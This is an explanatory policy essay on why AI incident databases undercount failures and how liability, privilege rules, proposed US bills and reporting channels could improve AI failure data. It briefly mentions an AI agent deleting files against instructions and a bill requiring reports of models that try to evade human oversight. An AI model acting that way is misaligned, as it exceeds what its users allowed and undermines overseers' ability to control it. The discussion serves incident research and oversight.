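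A second list of failures can sometimes help estimate how many are missing from the first. Suppose the second product still fails 100 times, its log contains 60 failures, insurers have records of 30, and 18 appear in both. The log contains 18 of the insurers' 30 cases, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all failures, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Lawsuits break that assumption by drawing attention to severe cases, which makes those cases more likely to appear on both lists. If 27 cases appeared on both, the estimate would fall to 60 ÷ 0.9, or about 67, and miss a third of the failures.

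### Which research uses survive

Databases can reliably show that a kind of failure is possible. One well-documented case of an AI agent deleting files against instructions is enough to justify testing other agents for the same fault, even if nobody knows how common it is. Researchers can also use the entries to categorize failures and design test scenarios, provided they don't assume that a category's share of entries matches its share of real failures.

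It is hard to find the cause of an AI failure from an incident database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that databases mostly record high-level information, such as that "distributional bias" caused a chatbot's offensive remarks. To explain the remarks, an engineer would need to know what the model was trained on and what the user had typed. Court documents and official investigations sometimes supply such details, so researchers looking for causes should start with incidents that have these records.

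The databases are well suited to studying public reactions, because reactions are usually public even when the technical facts are not. Richards and colleagues were able to trace how parents, police and politicians responded when fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey school, even though investigators had not recovered any of the images.

Incident counts are mostly unreliable for comparing countries or years. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through local news for more. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research. Mengesha and colleagues describe the opposite case, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes.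 The harm goes unrecorded if nobody can afford to sue and no journalist investigates.

Comparisons between companies and claims about growth have the same weakness. In 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported this claim as the finding of a study. McGregor lists the article among the database's achievements, but Abraham and colleagues' paper, which he co-wrote, treats the article as a reason to be more careful with such statements.

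Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts who read the individual reports can do better than a formula. Using only the database, they identified when Waymo and Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise stopped. These dates matter because the number of crashes depends largely on how many cars are on the road. But the researchers presumably already knew the industry's history, and experts who didn't might have missed these events.

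Comparing the number of database entries before and after a new liability law also can't show whether the law suppresses reporting. Companies supply so few entries that the total would change little if they stopped contributing. Lawsuits under the new law would generate press coverage and add entries, so the total could rise even as companies recorded less.

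## Rules and database designs that could yield better AI failure data

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to get companies to record and share more about AI failures. Some proposals would protect what companies write, some would penalise missing records, and some would start with the failures least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The protective proposals could also deprive injured people of evidence they need.

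### Protecting the investigation but not the facts

After interviewing breach lawyers, Schwarcz and colleagues proposed keeping a company's investigation of a breach out of plaintiffs' hands while requiring the company to disclose the facts. Milch (2021), in *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, had already outlined a similar rule, based on the 2005 federal privilege for hospitals' patient safety reports:

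1. The company investigates the breach and writes a full report.
2. It promptly shares the report with an approved outside organisation that collects lessons from many companies. Without this step, the report gets no protection.
3. The organisation can pass the report to researchers and others whom Congress approves, and the report stays privileged.
4. Plaintiffs can still obtain the logs and other evidence behind the report.

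Under this rule, the hospital and the developer in the triage case could write frankly about why the tool underestimated the urgency of the woman's condition. Her lawyer would get the log and her chart but not their analysis. The rule would mainly influence the company running the investigation and would do little to get a nurse to report the failure.

Lawyers described a sharp fall in written reports after the Capital One ruling, which suggests that companies would write more if the law protected those reports. Milch argues that letting companies share a report without losing privilege isn't enough, because they may not know whether the report is privileged in the first place. Congress tried that approach in 2015 for technical warnings about cyberattacks. Two years into the programme, only nine organisations outside the federal government were sharing data through its automated network,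 although Milch acknowledges other obstacles too.

Facts and analysis are harder to separate for AI than for a hacked server. A server log may show how an attacker got in, but a triage log shows only that the tool gave a low rating. To find out why, somebody has to rerun the model with small changes, such as entering the same symptoms for a man. If the developer's rerun is privileged, the woman's expert must be able to rerun the model too. An AI version of the rule would therefore have to treat the exact model version and its inputs as facts, and require the developer to preserve them.

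### Keeping reports out of court

Under the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and a company that files one does not waive any privilege and cannot be sued for having filed. The law also keeps the report, and any document the company created solely to prepare it, out of discovery and evidence. Plaintiffs can still demand documents written for another purpose, such as a memo engineers wrote to fix a model, even if the company attaches them to a report.

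This kind of rule mainly affects companies that already have to report, by letting them be more candid. It would also help the hypothetical developer that stood to lose $200,000 by reporting itself, because the report would no longer improve the plaintiff's chances.

Evidence is mixed on whether people report more incidents when the law limits the use of their reports in lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. But American hospitals file few medical device reports even though plaintiffs can rarely use them. Such limits probably work best alongside a duty to report that regulators enforce.

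The cyber law has yet to provide a test. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the responsible agency was still asking industry for comments on the reporting rules in February 2026. A separate 2015 law on voluntary sharing gives companies some immunity from lawsuits, but Congress had just extended it only until 30 September. Companies are unlikely to build a reporting programme around protection that may lapse within months.

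### Immunity for developers that publish known failures

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would offer developers much more than confidentiality. If a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used an AI tool to serve a client, the developer would be immune from liability for the tool's errors. In return, it would have to:

- publish a "model card" describing the tool's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
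- publish the instructions that shape the tool's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and justifying each omission in writing;
- tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes;
- update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode.

A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only if the delay led to harm. The bill does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, but it would override other state-law claims. In the triage case, the woman could still sue the hospital and the nurse.

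*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that professionals should remain responsible for their advice and need this information to choose tools. De Chiara and colleagues' model partly supports this argument, because operator liability alone works well in the model if everyone can see how accurate the AI is. However, the model card would have to be good enough for a hospital to compare tools. The bill requires only that the card match industry standards and be as rigorous as competitors' cards, so a vague card may be enough if every developer publishes vague ones.

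The update rule also gives developers a reason not to investigate. The 30 days start when the developer "discovers" a failure mode, so a developer that ignores a hospital's complaints about women with heart symptoms may have nothing to publish. The exception for recklessness would cover extreme cases, but developers that were merely negligent would keep their immunity. Congress could fix much of this by starting the 30 days when a reasonable developer would have discovered the failure mode.

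### Penalising missing records

Courts can also put pressure on companies that lack records. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a Florida hospital could not produce an adequate record of a sterilisation operation. The state's supreme court held that if a missing record prevents a patient from proving her case, the court should presume negligence unless the hospital proves otherwise. Federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Since 2015, they have generally required a finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost data before telling a jury to assume the data were unfavourable to that party. A developer that routinely deletes its logs before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit is therefore fairly safe from such an instruction.

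A rule for AI could specify which records to keep and let courts draw an adverse inference when those records are missing. This would put pressure on whoever controls the log, which is usually the developer if the tool runs on its servers. Courts should not draw the inference against a nurse, or against a hospital that has no access to the log. The EU's presumption of defect already puts similar pressure on developers that withhold evidence.

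The case for this rule is mostly theoretical, since there seems to be no study of whether *Valcin* improved hospital records. In the log example, the firm kept a log to avoid an adverse inference, but a poor log that satisfied the court was cheaper than a useful one. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, which would make a poor log easier to recognise. For a triage tool, the list could include the inputs, the rating, the software version and whether the nurse followed the rating. Such a list would still not require anyone to record why the tool failed.

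### Mandatory and voluntary reports in European aviation

The other proposals mostly affect companies, but the EU's aviation reporting rule, Regulation 376/2014, also protects the individuals who notice failures. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed kinds of safety events within 72 hours, and their employers must run a voluntary channel for reporting anything else. Neither employers nor authorities may use the reports to assign blame or liability. Employers cannot punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, though national criminal law still applies.

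A similar rule for AI would require the hospital to report the heart attack and let the nurse report near misses without risking her job.

Duties and protections changed together, as they did under Denmark's Patient Safety Act, so a count of reports could not separate their effects. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, provides separate evidence that duties can change behaviour. It found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not disclose thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

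Voluntary channels are less dependable. American railroads tried to copy NASA's reporting system for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim warn that AI developers may be just as reluctant, and that AI workers have almost no unions to help run such a programme. By contrast, the regulation requires European airlines to have a voluntary channel, though staff can decide whether to use it.

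GovAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report near misses, while piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports. But a regulator can enforce that duty only if it can find near misses that a developer didn't report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest making compliance easier instead. Companies could send a short notice first and the details later, and could anonymise and combine some reports. They also point out that under voluntary reporting, the most open companies attract the most scrutiny. In Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the business school, worries that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports.

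### Starting with security

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, and to label them as such. Governments already run systems for tracking software vulnerabilities, and companies are less likely to oppose a security database than one that documents harm to customers. In a security incident, the company that operates the AI is often the victim. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security reporting usually concerns attacks that harm the system's operator, whereas safety reporting concerns harm that the system does to others.

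But the best evidence that lawyers keep findings from being written down comes from security incidents. Customers can sue a hacked company for losing their data, even though the company may be a victim too. McGregor's advice therefore makes more sense for flaws nobody has yet exploited than for breaches that have already hurt someone.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. It defines a flaw as a condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A developer could therefore report that its triage tool underestimates how urgently women need care without naming a patient.

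NIST would only bring people together to consider a process for tracking incidents and assess whether one would be useful and worth the cost, with three years to report to Congress. The text contains no protection from lawsuits, so a developer's description of a flaw could later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about it. Given the slow start of the 2015 cyber programme, a voluntary database without such protection will probably receive few frank reports from developers. Independent researchers may use it more, since they don't usually expect to be sued over someone else's model.

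McGregor also advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's next product safer, but other companies would learn nothing unless it shared the lesson. He argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sharing also makes commercial sense, because without good statistics the public will blame the most responsible companies for harm that the least responsible one caused.

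### Where the bills stand

None of the federal bills had become law at the latest stage recorded for each.

| Bill | Main effect | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (S. 2081) | Immunity for developers that publish details and known failures | Senate Commerce Committee, no votes |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Voluntary reports to a national flaw database | Substitute text for the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
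| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Mandatory reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | House Energy and Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Transparency, independent evaluation and reporting | Two House committees, July 2026 |

The stages come from PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the committee's text. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

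H.R. 9477 would cover more than the state laws do. According to PYMNTS, it would require companies to report models that try to evade human oversight, and require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate draft by a House Democrat that would increase developers' liability and make it easier for injured people to sue them.

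### What injured people could lose

Legal protection for failure records can hide evidence from people with good claims and let careless companies avoid paying. How much this harms claimants depends on whether companies would have recorded the evidence without that protection.

Suppose a developer's product injures ten people a year and each injury causes $1 million in damage. Plaintiffs win 35% of cases with the logs alone and 50% if they also have the developer's own analysis. An investigation would cost $100,000 and prevent three of the injuries.

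- If plaintiffs can obtain the analysis, the developer expects to pay $3.6 million if it investigates and $3.5 million if it doesn't. It therefore doesn't investigate.
- If the law protects the analysis but not the logs, investigating costs the developer $2.55 million, so it goes ahead. The seven people who are still injured have the same 35% chance of winning as before, and three others are unharmed.
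- If the developer would have investigated anyway, for example because a regulator required it, protection only hurts plaintiffs. Seven injured people together expect $2.45 million instead of $3.5 million.

The case for shielding incident reports from use in lawsuits is strongest where companies rarely write them, because plaintiffs there would lose little evidence. Formal reports on cyber breaches, for example, are already rare. Hospitals write many incident reports, so patients who sue would lose more evidence under broad new protection.

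Plaintiffs may also need to show that a company had a warning. The senior nurse's e-mail about the third case in a month is an ordinary business record and would stay open to discovery under Milch's rule. If the nurse put the same words in a protected near-miss report instead, the woman might never learn that the hospital knew. Hospitals' lawyers would therefore have a reason to tell staff to stop using e-mail.

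Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting a company's report only if the company acts on it. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that regulators check whether they do. A company that reported a danger and then did nothing about it for, say, 90 days could lose protection for that report. Exceptions for reckless conduct are of limited help because a plaintiff may need the protected report to prove recklessness. A judge could read the report privately to decide whether the exception applies.

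A larger reform would pay injured people without requiring them to prove fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this no-fault compensation the net, liability the stick, and immunity in exchange for safety measures the carrot. The woman would then not need the hospital's analysis to get paid. But doctors in New Zealand, which has such a scheme, underreport errors almost as much as American doctors do, so a no-fault fund might compensate people without producing much better data.

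### Database fields that would reveal bias

Database operators can make improvements without waiting for Congress. A database can show why a particular report was filed, though it cannot recover failures that nobody recorded. The US drug database already does some of this by recording who filed each report. Without that information, researchers could not have told that lawyers had filed most of the isotretinoin reports.

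The table below is a sample public record for the triage case, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What it helps an analyst notice |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 9 June: patient rated low priority, waited three hours, had a heart attack | Duplicate reports |
| System | Triage tool, version 4.2, hosted by the developer | Failures limited to one version |
| User's response | Nurse accepted the rating | Whether human checks work |
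| Who reported, and when | Hospital's patient safety office, 30 June | Groups that report more than others |
| How the reporter found out | Chart and log review after the injury | Failures found only because someone was hurt |
| Duty to report | None | Increases caused by a new legal duty |
| Who could be liable | Hospital, nurse, developer; by contract, the developer pays for wrong outputs | Reporters with a reason to blame someone else |
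| Lawsuit | Patient's lawyer wrote to the hospital on 23 June; no lawsuit filed | Stimulated reporting |
| Amount of use | 4,000 ratings at this hospital in June; 90,000 at all hospitals | Increases caused by wider use |
| Who investigated | Hospital, using the developer's logs | Findings that suit the investigator |
| Role of the AI | Probable cause of the delay | How certain the link is |

The hospital reported the case a week after hearing from the patient's lawyer, so an analyst measuring how often hospitals report without legal pressure should exclude it. The contract also gives the hospital a financial reason to blame the tool, so readers should be somewhat sceptical of "probable" until someone independent has checked the log.

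The use figures let analysts calculate reports per rating, though not the tool's failure rate. They also help analysts interpret trends. If reports double while ratings triple, reports per rating have fallen by a third.

Long forms discourage reporting, so the hospital should fill in only what it knows first-hand. Editors could look up lawsuits in court records, and the developer could supply monthly use figures. Developers may refuse unless the law requires them to, and even NHTSA has declined to require routine mileage figures from robotaxi companies. The liability field should list the parties an injured person could claim against, without judging who was at fault. Every field should offer "unknown" as a separate option from "none". Editors should date each change so that readers don't assume a lawsuit filed a year later prompted the original report.

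Failure reports about AI agents need additional fields. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording which tools an agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much autonomy it had. They also warn that such reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. The most sensitive technical details therefore belong in restricted files.

### A separate channel for near misses

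The heart attack belongs in a public record because someone was hurt, and the patient, other hospitals and the public all have an interest in it. If the nurse had overruled the rating in time, her account would belong in a confidential channel, which could work like this:

1. The nurse presses a button in the triage tool and says in a sentence or two why she disagreed. The system attaches the version, inputs and rating.
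2. An independent body with no power to punish anyone receives the report, asks her any questions and then deletes her name and the hospital's.
3. It keeps the product and version, which NASA's aviation system left out to win the industry's support.
4. When several hospitals report the same failure, it publishes a warning that names the product but not the hospitals. If the danger is urgent, it doesn't wait for more reports.

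The button matters because people rarely take problems to a government agency. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty products in which 81% of consumers had complained to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to an authority.

Removing names may not hide a hospital's identity if it is the only one using a particular version. The independent body could then leave the version out of its public warning but still tell the developer which one it was. Developers may also dislike a channel that names their products because lawsuits could follow, so lawmakers would probably have to require them to include the button.

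Some near misses will turn out to be injuries. If a nurse overrules an AI tool but doctors later find that the short delay damaged the patient's heart, the hospital should file a public record of the harm. The nurse's original account could stay confidential, but the patient should still have access to the tool's log and their own chart. Otherwise, a hospital could hide an injury by first reporting it as a near miss.
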